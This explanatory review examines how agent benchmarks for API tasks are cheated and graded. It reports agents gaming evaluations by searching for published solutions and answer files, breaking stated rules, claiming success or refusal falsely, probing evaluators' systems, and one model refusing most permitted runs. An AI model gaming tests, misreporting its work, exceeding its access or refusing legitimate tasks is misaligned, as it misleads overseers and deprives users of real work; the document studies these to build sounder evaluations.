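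An audit like this is weak evidence of how often agents cheat, because BenchJack had the benchmark's code and explicit instructions to find weaknesses. An ordinary agent has a task to do and may never notice them. If BenchJack gets a near-perfect score on a benchmark, a high score there doesn't prove ability by itself. To learn whether a particular agent took a shortcut, a tester still has to read its logs. None of the ten benchmarks is mainly a test of finding and combining web APIs, so the audit doesn't establish that AutomationBench or APIFlow-Bench has the same flaws.

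A coding agent patched each benchmark, and BenchJack then attacked it again. The patches stopped almost all the original methods of cheating, but on most of the benchmarks BenchJack found others that worked on more than half as many tasks as before. On four benchmarks with sounder designs, after up to three rounds of repairs, BenchJack could cheat on fewer than 10% of the tasks, and on none in WebArena or the desktop-computing benchmark OSWorld. A different attacker might still find ways to cheat, since BenchJack both guided the repairs and tested them.

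### From pass rate to solve rate

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how much shortcuts can inflate a score. They work at Dreadnode, a security company whose software ran the tests. They gave 22 models the 23 medium-difficulty puzzles in Cybench, in which an agent must break into a system or analyze a program to obtain a secret string. The agents could search the web, and many of the puzzles come from past competitions with published solutions. In the first set of runs, the instructions did not forbid looking up those solutions.

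The pass rate is the share of runs the grader accepted. The solve rate counts only passes with no sign of cheating. There were 22 × 23 = 506 runs, of which 210 passed, for a pass rate of 41.5%. In 78 of those passes, or 37.1%, the agent had looked for a published solution or for the answer in the test's own files. That leaves 132 clean passes, so the solve rate is

132 / 506 = 41.5% × (1 − 0.371) ≈ 26.1%.

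The difference varied widely between models. The last column below comes from a second set of runs, in which agents were instructed to solve the puzzles legitimately.

| Model | Passed, no rule | Clean passes, no rule | Clean passes, with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 |

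GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both passed 19 puzzles when no rule forbade looking for the answers. Counting only clean passes, those where the model hadn't looked, GPT-5.5 tied for first and Opus 4.8 came eighth. When models were then told not to look, Opus 4.8 solved 20 puzzles cleanly, more than any other model. It evidently could solve most of them without the answers, but had looked for them anyway.

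A solve rate that counts every cheated pass as a failure can underestimate ability, because an agent that looked up a solution might have succeeded without it. Kouremetis and colleagues also marked a run as cheated if the agent searched for a published solution, whether or not the search helped. Across all models with valid runs, the solve rate rose to 36.0% with the rule.

Another way to estimate ability is to leave out the 167 runs in which the agent tried to cheat, including 89 that failed. Agents passed 132 of the remaining 339 runs, or 38.9%. This estimate may be too high, because agents may have cheated more often on the puzzles they found hardest. Still, both calculations suggest that these models could solve more than 26.1% of the puzzles by themselves. The solve rate is worth reporting anyway, because it counts only the successes that the logs support.

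The results for individual models are uncertain because each model attempted each puzzle only once per set of instructions. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model could differ by about four puzzles through chance. The drop from 19 to 8 for Opus 4.8 is much larger than that, but the difference between 15 and 12 for Opus 4.6 could be due to chance.

In Dreadnode's tests, agents passed by cheating in 15.4% of all runs (78 of 506), about 50 times CAISI's 0.3% for the same benchmark. Dreadnode tested newer models and defined cheating more broadly, which explains some of the difference. Its agents also had dedicated web search tools, while CAISI found agents reaching the web through general programming tools.

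These rates don't apply to API tests. The tasks were in cybersecurity, where breaking into a system is often the assignment, and many of the competition solutions were already online. An invented billing service, by contrast, has no solutions online before the benchmark is published.

### Telling agents not to cheat

Kouremetis and colleagues tested two versions of a rule. In the standard version, they told agents to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the answer online or in the test's files. In the severe version, they listed the forbidden actions, warned that the evaluation was monitored and threatened automatic failure.

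| Instructions | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Passes that involved cheating | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0% | 78 of 210 (37.1%) | 26.1% |
| Standard rule | 18.6% | 30 of 204 (14.7%) | 36.0% |
| Severe rule | 8.5% | 11 of 185 (5.9%) | 34.4% |

The share of all runs with a cheating attempt, including failed attempts, fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Among passing runs alone, the share fell from 37.1% to 5.9%.

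Even with the severe rule, eight models got at least one pass by cheating. Cases of web cheating fell from 161 to 25, but cases of searching the test's own files and systems rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had never searched there began to do so. A rule against web searches may therefore be of limited use if the answer is also on the agent's machine.

The company's shorter post about the study (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the rules made four models cheat more, but according to the paper, chance could explain such increases.

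The rules of an API test should forbid the agent from using reference answers or grading files, wherever it finds them. They should not ban looking at environment variables in general, because the agent may have to read its billing key from one to do its job.

### Accidents and broken rules

An agent that follows a link nobody told it to avoid has behaved differently from one that reads a rule and breaks it, but neither run is evidence that the agent can find and use an API. Hamin and Edelman's definition of cheating covers both cases because it depends on whether the way the agent got the answer undermines the measurement.

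The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI says that the label does not necessarily imply intent to deceive. Every model it tested for cheating in cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

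Asking an agent about its intentions doesn't settle whether it meant to cheat. When AISI asked models about their attempts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was allowed, and may have believed it. Their written reasoning didn't settle the question either, because they often cheated without mentioning it there.

Clear rules provide better evidence of deliberate cheating. Dreadnode found seven cases under the severe rule in which the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it, so the violations were not accidental. Without a rule, a search for a published solution might have been just ordinary research, since the agents were free to use every tool they had.

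An agent can find an answer key by accident and then misuse it. Suppose its token can read 30 repositories and the question could concern any of them. The agent might open the benchmark's repository while looking through them. If it then sees a file labeled as reference answers, it should recognize that copying from it is a problem. The best response would be to ignore the file and tell the user about it.

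As with borrowed credentials, a tester should record the task result separately from any rule the agent broke. An agent that looked for the answer key, found nothing and then did the whole task properly may have the ability being tested, but a company deciding whether to trust it with a token would want to know that it had looked for the key.

### Closing the routes

The simplest way to prevent a leak like SlackBench's is to give the agent a credential that opens only what the task needs. But an agent that can open only the relevant repository doesn't have to search for it, whereas real employees often have access to hundreds. A tester can keep the search difficult by creating a separate account for the agent, filling it with realistic but irrelevant repositories, and storing the benchmark and its answers under another account that the agent can't access. This takes more work than reusing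 a researcher's own token.

Restricting network access keeps agents from getting the answers through public datasets and download links. In *HarnessFlow* (2026), every agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it can contact only the service that runs its model. It reaches the benchmark's tools through a dedicated server. This restriction suits a simulated billing service, which needs nothing from outside. It would rule out the SlackBench questions that require information from the internet, and any test of whether an agent can find a suitable service on the open web.

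Testers often have good reasons to give agents internet access. CAISI did so on its SWE-bench tests to let agents install the software they needed. AISI did so in a cybersecurity evaluation because a human attacker would have access too. Testers can limit agents to a list of approved sites, but agents can still find answers through those sites. In CAISI's tests, the model o3 used the software installer to download a newer version of the program it was supposed to repair, then read the fix. To prevent this, the tester would also have to provide a fixed set of older versions.

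Isolation matters more if a task has no solution. AISI once made a cybersecurity task impossible by setting it up incorrectly. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed and set off a security alert. A tester who revokes a credential to see whether an agent reports the problem should expect some agents to look for another way in.

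The most reliable way to prevent a leaked answer file is to keep the answers where the agent can't reach them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading submitted code in a separate environment and removing later project history from the agent's copy. In the invoice job, the tester could create new invoices for each run and calculate the totals on another machine after the agent finishes. No answer file would then exist during the run, but the tester would also have to keep the invoice-generating program away from the agent.

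Keeping the answer key out of the agent's reach barely reduces realism, since a real billing service doesn't come with one. But keeping the answers secret from other researchers makes it hard for them to check whether the answers are right. Vaghasiya and colleagues could check graders' verdicts only because the benchmarks were open to inspection. SlackBench's policy of sharing answers on request still allows that kind of check.

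Reviewing logs doesn't restrict the agent, so it doesn't make the test less realistic, but it takes time and reviewers miss things. Dreadnode had a language model read every log, but the model overlooked signs of cheating in logs of more than 100 messages, and the average log had about 111. Dreadnode then added an automatic search for suspicious commands, had the model reconsider cases where it and the search disagreed, and sent the unresolved ones to a person. AISI reviews logs by hand for all its published capability evaluations and says that this delays reliable results.

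A tester could make the review easier with a decoy, such as a fake answer key with slightly wrong totals. If the agent posts those exact totals, the tester knows where they came from without reading the whole log. The decoy makes the setting less realistic, and it wouldn't expose an agent that opened the file and then checked its contents against the billing service, though the log would still record that the agent opened it.

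## Grading the work as well as the result

An agent that copies the invoice totals from a leaked file posts the same table as one that reads all four pages, so a grader that checks only the table has to give both the same mark. To tell them apart, it needs a record of how each agent got its answer. But a grader that requires one method will fail agents that found another good one.

### Four graders for the invoice job

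| Grader | What it checks | A correct run it may reject | A faulty run it may accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference sequence | Whether the calls match a recorded list | Fetches all 60 names through one bulk endpoint | Makes every listed call but adds up the amounts wrongly |
| End state | Whether the channel holds the right table | Posts the right totals in an unexpected format | Posts totals from a leaked file |
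| Factual claims | Whether the agent's reply contains the right totals | Posts the table and replies only "Done" | Replies with the right totals but posts nothing |
| Tracing | Whether the amounts came from the right responses | Reads the right amounts from an endpoint the tester overlooked | Reads them with a colleague's token |

Requiring an agent's calls to match a recorded sequence is usually the strictest way to grade them. The agent may look up the channel at any point before it posts, and it can make the 60 name lookups in any of 60! (about 8 × 10⁸¹) orders, so a fair grader has to ignore the order of calls that don't depend on each other.

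*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent explore real MCP servers, records a successful run and reduces it to the calls and values that a solution needs. The grader enforces an order only where one step depends on another, and accepts any tool from a list of equivalents. Some tasks also have "minefields", forbidden actions that fail the run at once.

Only 15.5% of the 4,651 required tool calls have more than one accepted tool. The researchers also test models against recorded responses, so a call that wasn't in the original run returns an error, and an agent that finds a completely new route fails. When people reviewed 750 results from one model, they agreed with the grader 74% of the time. They agreed with about 95% of its passes, so most disagreements were over runs it failed.

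Grading the agent's claims avoids this problem because the agent's route doesn't matter, but it requires a correct answer key. In the same review, only 79% of the reference answers were fully correct. Answers based on live data also go out of date. If a language model does the grading, its judgments may vary too. Vaghasiya and colleagues evaluated one setup 23 times with LiveMCPBench and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%.

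An agent can also make false claims about what it did. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports that one family of models made a forbidden change while stating that it had refused. Comparing the database before and after the run revealed the change, which grading from the transcript would have missed.

A tester can require a run to pass several graders, but their wrongful rejections then add up. If three graders each independently reject 5% of correct runs, only about 86% of correct runs pass all three (0.95³). Reporting each grader's verdict separately makes wrongful rejections easier to find. In Vaghasiya and colleagues' benchmark, code checks the facts, and a language model judges only qualities such as clear communication. The model can't overturn a failed factual check. They report that their grader agreed with experts on 95.5% of runs.

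### Comparing the systems before and after

Agent-Diff, by Pysklo and colleagues, grades agents on the end state of the whole simulated service, including records unrelated to the task. For each of the benchmark's 224 tasks, its software copies the database before and after the run, then lists every record the agent added, deleted or changed.

Each task comes with conditions for this list, and each condition specifies the kind of change, the kind of record, the values the record should contain and the number of such changes. For the invoice job, the list should show one new message in the right channel, containing all 60 totals.

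Agent-Diff also applies a closed-world rule. Every change must either match a condition or affect only fields that the task tells the grader to ignore, such as the time of the last update. Any other change is a side effect and fails the task. If C is 1 for a run without side effects and 0 otherwise, and the run meets m of n conditions, then

pass = C if m = n, and 0 otherwise

partial score = C × m/n.

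An agent that posts a perfect table but also renames the channel therefore gets zero on both measures. AutomationBench's checks against emailing the wrong teams cover only mistakes that someone anticipated, whereas the closed-world rule also catches unexpected ones. But the rule also fails an agent for harmless extras, such as adding a check mark to its own message.

τ-bench appears to catch changes to unrelated records, although Pysklo and colleagues say it would miss them. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the final database has to equal the one that the reference actions produce, so an extra change would make the run fail. Agent-Diff's advantage is instead its flexibility, because a condition can accept any message that contains the required text.

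Without documentation, the nine models passed between 29% (Llama 4 Scout) and 76% (DeepSeek-V3.2) of Agent-Diff's tasks. In one failed run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organize files in a "hub" on the file-management service Box. It tried a different feature called collections, got empty responses and reported success anyway. The database comparison showed that no hub existed.

The comparison can't show whether an agent read something, because reading leaves the data unchanged. One Box task asks the agent to find two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis and delete the misplaced one. The agent must then read the other copy and tag it "Latin_America" if it mentions Argentina. An agent can guess that the file mentions Argentina and add the tag without opening it.

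The final comparison can also miss temporary changes. An agent might post the totals to the wrong channel, notice the mistake and delete the message. People may already have read it, but the comparison won't detect it if the service keeps no trace of deleted messages. A record of every action, like the ledger in Li's study of duplicate requests, would reveal the mistake.

State graders also depend on the simulated tools working as described. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, examined 34 tools that change data in four benchmarks and confirmed seven defects. One τ²-bench tool is supposed to add mobile data only to an active phone line, but the check was disabled, so the tool added 40 gigabytes to a suspended line and billed the customer $80. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers this defect, so it may have had little effect on published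 scores.

MedAgentBench, which simulates electronic health records, has a more serious problem. When an agent tries to change a record, the benchmark reports success but never makes the change. The grader then checks whether the agent sent the right request. Bellibatlu and colleagues object to the false message, not to the simplification, which the benchmark's paper documents. A careful agent that read the record again would find its change missing and might reasonably try to fix the record.

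### Tracing a value to its source

APIFlow-Bench, by Wan and colleagues, also checks where the agent's data came from. In each environment, the simulated service returns a distinctive canary value only on the correct path. In the expired-token ticket, that value is the live reading.

An agent passes only if the canary is in its final workspace and a data-flow check connects the canary to the response that should have supplied it. A second check compares the agent's answer with the reference, field by field. An agent that found the correct reading in a leaked file would fail, because no response from the service had supplied it. This protection is missing for 28 of the 241 single subtasks, where the grader has no task-specific requirements for the state and relies on the answer and a few structural checks.

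Tracing is easiest when the agent only has to copy a value. If Alder Foods owes €4,120 on three invoices, no API response contains that total, so the tester would have to trace the three amounts separately. Alternatively, the tester could ask for something that an agent learns only by reading to the end, such as the identifier of the last invoice on page four.

### Testing the grader before the models

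Before a subtask enters APIFlow-Bench, its grader has to judge three runs correctly, without any language model taking part:

1. It must fail an empty run, in which the agent does nothing.
2. It must pass the reference solution.
3. It must fail a corrupted run, in which the researchers' software has spoiled the evidence for one of the checks. The software repeats this for every check.

The corrupted runs reveal checks that always pass. Suppose the invoice grader is meant to check that a message exists and that its totals are right, but a programming error makes the second check always succeed. The empty run still fails because there is no message, and the reference solution still passes. The error becomes visible only when a message with wrong totals passes when it should fail.

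*Veritas* (2026) uses a harder kind of faulty run for other benchmarks. These runs resemble an agent that stops early, because they execute only the first three quarters of a reference script or leave out the last line that has an effect. It's also worth running the full reference solution. In the *Veritas* researchers' environment, the reference solutions failed their own tests on 22 of 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks.

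A grader can be sound even though the task is impossible for an agent, which is why a model must also solve each subtask in at least three of ten attempts. Wan and colleagues chose a weaker model for this because a model as strong as the one that wrote the tasks passed too easily. If the model's true success rate is p and its attempts are independent, the chance that a subtask is admitted is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹ − 45p²(1 − p)⁸.

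A subtask's chance of passing the test is about 95% if the weaker model's success rate on it is 50%, 62% if the rate is 30%, and 7% if it is 10%. The test therefore removes most subtasks that the weaker model rarely solves, including some that are fair but difficult.

When a subtask fails this test, another model revises it using the records of the failed attempts. By default, the software allows three rounds of revision and one replacement. If the subtask still fails, the chain ends at the last good one, so one of the 13 environments stops after five subtasks and another after 14. The models that wrote, revised and test-solved the subtasks all belong to one family, which also has models on the leaderboard. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that those models may have some advantage, although the leader on the longest chains comes from a different family.

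Finally, the software replays each finished chain, and the full reference solution must pass. Where a later subtask needs an earlier result, the software also runs the solution to the last subtask alone. That run must fail, because otherwise an agent could skip the rest of the chain. A separate check blocks publication if a value in the agent's starting files equals one of the answers. The researchers verified 465 of the 467 tasks by replay and listed the two exceptions.

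### Six flaws that the tests missed

A reviewer then tried to break the finished grader by hand, rather than with a program like BenchJack. The reviewer looked for correct solutions the grader rejected and wrong ones it accepted, and found six flaws.

| Ability | Flaw | Consequence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema repair | The grader expected status code 200, but the service returned 201 for a newly created record | Rejected correct work | Accept both codes |
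| Statefulness | The grader required amounts in US dollars, but nothing told the agent the currency | Rejected correct work | Compare only the numbers |
| Schema repair | The graded value appeared in data that the agent already had | Accepted a copied value | Use a value that only the correct path supplies |
| Pagination | A summary endpoint also gave the total | Accepted a run that never turned a page | Remove the total and require a marker from the last page |
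| Multistep execution | An agent could guess the address of the final value | Accepted a run that skipped the chain | Use an identifier that agents can't guess and require the earlier steps |
| Multistep execution | An agent could read a value before the publishing step that should have produced it | Accepted a run without that step | Withhold the value until the agent publishes |

All published scores date from after the repairs. The researchers reran each exploit to confirm that it now failed, and each correct solution to confirm that it passed.

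The earlier tests could easily miss these flaws. An empty run includes no guessed addresses, and a corrupted run shows only that the grader detects bad evidence, so neither reveals a second way to get good evidence. The reference solution also couldn't expose the wrongly required status code if its response happened to have code 200.

Reading one total from the summary endpoint was a sensible way for an agent to answer a question about a total. The task was flawed because it was meant to test pagination, but agents could answer it without paginating. The two flaws that caused correct work to be rejected are equally important, because they would have made capable agents look worse than they were.

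Wan and colleagues had one reviewer make a single pass and didn't record what the reviewer tried, so there is no good way to estimate how many flaws remain. With two independent reviewers, a tester could roughly estimate the total number of flaws from the overlap. If each found six flaws and three were the same, the estimate would be 6 × 6 / 3 = 12, assuming all the flaws were equally easy to find. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) had four reviewers search for loopholes and overly strict scoring. It also used a second scoring program that recomputed the expected results from the task descriptions and data.

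### Requirements that an agent can't discover

A tester can make almost any task harder by hiding a requirement. Suppose the billing service rejected every request without a certain header, and neither the documentation nor the error message mentioned the header. A careful agent would report that it was blocked, and the grader would mark it wrong. A reckless agent might try headers at random, and if it tried five of ten plausible ones, it would pass half the time.

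Such a test would rank the reckless agent above the careful one, which is why Wan and colleagues forbid hidden requirements. They found that adding discoverable obstacles didn't make tasks much harder, because models could work them out, but hidden ones reduced the weaker model's success rate to zero.

Real services have undocumented requirements, so testers benefit from knowing how an agent responds to one. They can include such a case fairly by counting an accurate report of the problem as a pass. APIFlow-Bench has tools for asking a question and for reporting a blockage, but it only records an agent's choice to stop this way separately and doesn't count it as a pass.

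Despite the rule, 18 of the 226 chains may contain hidden requirements of another kind. In all 18, the grader checks intermediate steps that aren't in the agent's instruction, which describes a single goal. All 19 models failed all five attempts at each of these chains, a total of 1,710 runs. The 18 include the two chains with 20 subtasks that no model passed. Wan and colleagues call the chains "cells" because each combines one environment with one chain length. Seventeen of the 18 come from two environments.

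The admission tests couldn't detect this. The weaker model attempted each subtask separately, with its own instruction, and never attempted a whole chain. The replay used the reference solution, which includes the unstated steps.

An unexplained error at least shows an agent that something is wrong, but an unstated check in the grader may give no sign. An agent could therefore follow the instruction fully and have no reason to report a problem. Agents asked for clarification or reported a blockage in only eight of the 1,710 runs, and one small model accounted for six of those. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that models submit wrong answers instead of stopping. They may be right, but the low count is weak evidence if the agents had no way to detect the missing steps.

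It is also possible that the chains are just difficult. If each model had a 14.6% chance of passing a given chain at least once in five attempts, all 19 would still fail it about 5% of the time (0.854¹⁹). The models come from only about seven independent development efforts, and if those are the right units to count, the chance of passing could be as high as 34.8% with the same 5% chance that all fail. Leaving these chains out raises the overall pass rate from 77.0% to 83.7%.

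The researchers could help show which explanation is right by adding the missing steps to the instructions and running the 18 chains again. If models then passed, the original instructions probably caused the failures.

Other developers look for unstated requirements before release. *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark for writing server software, has an AI reviewer compare proposed tests with the specification that agents can see. The reviewer removed 113 tests, mostly because they were based on reading too much into the task, made unsupported demands or relied on gaps in the written specification. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) also has a model check whether each task's exact instruction is clear and complete. A check like this, applied to whole chains, might have flagged the 18 before any model ran.

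### When doing nothing earns a pass

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues published in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, covers many of the same problems. It has 43 checks in three groups: whether a task requires the ability it claims to test, whether the grader recognizes success, and whether the developers report the limitations. For end-state grading, the checklist asks three things:

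- Does the grader accept every state that a successful agent could produce?
- Does it look at data that should not have changed?
- Is the required change complex enough that a trivial action won't produce it?

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with their tasks, seven had problems with their graders, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

Their best-known finding is that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. In these tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. On the airline tasks, the idle agent beat an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

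A few other tasks (2% for the airline and 3.6% for the shop) required the agent's reply to contain exact text from the database. An agent could pass these by printing the entire database.

The problem with idle agents apparently remains. Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues developed τ-bench, has since corrected wrong answers and tightened some criteria, but its announcement doesn't mention idle agents. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* reports that the March 2026 version still grades airline tasks by the final database and any required information in the replies. In November 2026, *Veritas* found 23 airline tasks on which an agent that does nothing gets full marks. It very likely used the corrected version, because it also tested the banking tasks, which first appeared in March. If the airline set still has 50 tasks, that is 46% of them, compared with 38% originally.

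Developers have repaired other faults. *SABER* (2025) describes airline tasks with contradictory booking rules, and shop tasks with instructions to use "the credit card" when the customer has several. Its researchers released a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. *Benchmark*, a page on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reports known faults in nearly half of the 50 original airline tasks and points to a version without them.

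Agents need to be able to refuse forbidden requests, so it would be better to fix these tasks than to remove them. The grader could check that the agent looked up the booking and gave the customer the correct reason for refusing. APIFlow-Bench's empty run would have exposed the fault before release.

Until the tasks improve, testers can report results separately for those that an idle agent passes. Suppose an agent passes 30 of the 50 original airline tasks, for a score of 60%. If those 30 include all 19 that an idle agent passes, the score on the remaining tasks is only 11 out of 31, or about 35%.

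### What tracing misses

Tracing shows which response supplied a value, but not how the agent knew which call to make. This matters for APIFlow-Bench because Wan and colleagues have published the expected answers, nearly all the reference solutions and 44,362 run records. A leaked answer doesn't help an agent by itself, but a model trained on the solutions could remember the right calls, make them and get the canary value from the correct response. Its trace would look the same as that of a model that had read the documentation.

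Wan and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The scores in their paper predate the release, so the published solutions can't have affected those scores, but later models may have trained on the solutions. Every task contains a unique string that developers can use to exclude it from their training data, but this works only if they choose to look for the string. The researchers also plan a private set of tasks. Because software generates the environments, they could test a model in new environments of the same kind. A much higher score on the published tasks than in the new environments would suggest memorization.

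An agent's ordinary knowledge of an API doesn't show in a trace either, but a tester can study its effect by changing what the agent receives. Pysklo and colleagues ran their tasks with and without documentation. Box had released the API for its hubs in July 2025, after most of the models' training cutoffs. Documentation raised the average score by 19.0 points on hub tasks and by 3.4 points on other Box tasks. Without it, the models probably relied on memory for Box's older endpoints.

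The harness can also give away the solution, as it did when one agent's prompt included τ-bench test tasks as worked examples. The tester has to inspect the prompt to catch this, because an agent that follows such an example still makes real calls and gets real responses, and tracing would show nothing unusual.

An agent could take every amount in its table from the right response and still do something it shouldn't along the way, such as reading the invoices with a colleague's token or canceling one by mistake. Detecting the borrowed token requires a record of which credential the agent used. Comparing the billing service before and after the run would reveal the canceled invoice.

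## Reading the scores

A grader marks each run as a pass or a fail, and a leaderboard averages thousands of these results into one percentage. Two models can both score low for unrelated reasons.

On Postman's leaderboard for APIFlow-Bench, 22 of the 24 models passed between 81% and 97% of their runs on 69 tasks created as easy. MiniMax M3 passed 49.3%, and Claude Fable 5 passed 15.9%. Fable 5 refused in 85.2% of its runs, so its score is a poor measure of its skill with APIs. MiniMax M3 never refused, but it averaged 112 tool calls per run, while the 22 higher-scoring models averaged between 8 and 15. It also ran into an API error in 340 of its 345 runs. It may be weak, or it may not work properly with this harness.

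The leaderboard also counts passes separately for runs in which the API returned an error. GPT-5.4 Mini passed 70 of 108 such runs (65%) and 211 of its other 237 (89%). Claude Sonnet 5 passed 90 of 91 (99%) and 246 of 254 (97%), so errors hardly affected it. A careless agent causes some of its own errors, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is more useful to a developer than GPT-5.4 Mini's total of 81.4%.

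### Pass rates by ability

Wan and colleagues report a pass rate for each of the seven abilities they test, pooled over 19 models and all task lengths. The last column leaves out the 18 chains that no model passed.

| Ability | Runs | All tasks | Without the 18 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 6,932 | 76.1% | 80.5% |
| Authentication | 6,078 | 80.7% | 86.1% |
| Error recovery | 7,217 | 84.6% | 89.3% |
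| Pagination | 4,840 | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| Statefulness | 7,215 | 88.4% | 90.8% |
| Schema repair | 5,604 | 88.9% | 92.0% |
| Multistep execution (carrying state across calls) | 6,457 | 91.2% | 92.6% |

The abilities rank in the same order in both columns, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrinks from 15.1 points to 12.1. Each of the 18 chains accounts for 95 runs, and the two columns together imply that discovery, authentication and error recovery have four chains each, while the other four abilities share the remaining six. If the chains failed because of unclear instructions, the "all tasks" column makes the three lowest-scoring abilities look worse than they are.

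Each chain is labeled only with its dominant ability, so every run counts in exactly one row, and the rows add up to the 44,343 completed runs. If a chain counted under every ability it used, one failure would lower the scores in several rows, even if only one ability caused it.

Each chain has only one label, so a failure at any step counts against that label's pass rate. A chain labelled "discovery" may also require the agent to renew a token and read several pages, and stopping at page one lowers the discovery rate. Similarly, choosing a wrong endpoint in a pagination chain lowers the pagination rate. The 76.1% discovery rate is therefore the pass rate on tasks mainly about discovery, not the chance that an agent finds the right endpoint. The rows may also contain different proportions of short and long chains, and long chains have lower pass rates.

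A table based only on the 241 single subtasks would come closer to measuring each ability, and anyone can calculate one from the published run records. "Discovery" in that table would still mean only choosing among similar endpoints.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Testers who run each task several times can report two quite different numbers. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent passes a task with probability p and the runs are independent,

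pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ.

An agent with a 90% chance of success per run has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, but only a 59% chance of succeeding in all five.

A tester doesn't know p and has to estimate both numbers from c successes in n runs. Yao and colleagues give a formula for pass@k alongside the one for pass^k:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The agent that succeeded in six of eight runs had a pass^4 of about 21%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the eight runs include at least one success.

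A benchmark score is an average over tasks, so agents with the same score can differ in consistency. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of passing every task, while another always passes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth. Both average 90% per run, but pass^5, the average chance of passing a task in all five runs, is 59% for the first agent and 90% for the second. The second is easier to work with because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

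On the full set of APIFlow-Bench tasks, the choice of measure changes how far apart the 19 models appear.

| Measure | Lowest model | Highest model | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five runs passed | 85.4% | 92.3% | 7 points |
| Average run | 68.5% | 89.0% | 20.5 points |
| All five runs passed | 42.2% | 86.1% | 44 points |

No model ever passed any of the 18 chains, so none could have scored above about 96% for passing at least once. Even the weakest model can pass most of the other tasks at least once in five attempts. Wan and colleagues calculate that 19 equally good models would differ by about seven points on the all-five measure by chance. Tasks in the same API environment share difficulties, which would raise that figure, but probably not to 44.

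GPT-5.4 Mini's all-five score is 26.3 points below its average, while the gap for the strongest models is between 1.8 and 3.8 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, has the highest best-of-five score, so it mainly lacks consistency.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran each model 20 times on each of the 507 simulated business tasks in their benchmark, which cover areas such as retail, travel and car insurance. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its runs, and it passed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed only about 0.03% of them all 20 times, so it must be reliable on some tasks and poor at others. Qwen3.8-27B passed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% all 20 times.

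Pass^k is the better measure for a job that writes to real systems. An agent that needs five attempts at the invoice job may leave four wrong tables in the channel before it posts the right one. Pass@k suits work where failed attempts do no harm and a good one is easy to recognize, such as writing code that comes with reliable tests.

The right k depends on how often the job will run. If the invoice job runs every Monday, it runs 13 times a quarter. An agent with a 95% chance of succeeding each week has a 51% chance of finishing the quarter without a failure. At 99% each week, that chance rises to 88%.

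Pass^k still treats all failures alike. An agent that reports an expired credential and stops does much less damage than one that posts wrong totals, so a tester should count wrong changes separately from other failures.

The pass mark matters too when a grader gives partial credit. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ranks models by pass^3 with a pass mark of 0.75. Raising the mark to 0.90 lowered the rank correlation with the original order to 0.74, so roughly one pair of models in eight swapped places.

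According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only the average pass rate, too often from a single run per task. Nobody can calculate consistency from such data. Princeton's *Benchmark* page is better because it has separate columns for accuracy and consistency.

### How certain a ranking is

Each of the 19 models made 55 runs on the longest APIFlow-Bench chains, for a total of 1,045. The 55 runs were five attempts in each of eleven API environments, which Wan and colleagues call "worlds". If a world contains something a model can't handle, the model will probably fail there all five times, so the later attempts add little information about how it would do in a new world.

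For n independent runs with a pass rate of p, an approximate 90% interval is

p ± 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

GPT-5.5 passed 72.7% of its 55 runs, so this formula gives an interval from about 63% to 83%. Wan and colleagues instead kept each world's runs together. They drew eleven worlds at random, allowing repeats, and calculated the pass rate from all the runs in those worlds. Repeating this 2,000 times gave an interval from 45.5% to 90.9%. That is about as wide as the formula gives for eleven independent runs, and more than twice as wide as it gives for 55.

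The choice of method changes whether the models' intervals overlap. GPT-5.4 Mini scored lowest, at 43.6%. Under the simple formula, its interval would end at 55%, well below the start of GPT-5.5's. When whole worlds are resampled, its interval extends to 63.6%, and the intervals of all 19 models overlap.

Models with overlapping intervals may still differ in ability. All 19 faced the same worlds, so a tester could subtract one model's score from another's in each world and calculate an interval for the difference. A world that every model fails would then no longer obscure the comparison. Adding more worlds would also help, but more runs in the same eleven would mainly improve the estimates of consistency.

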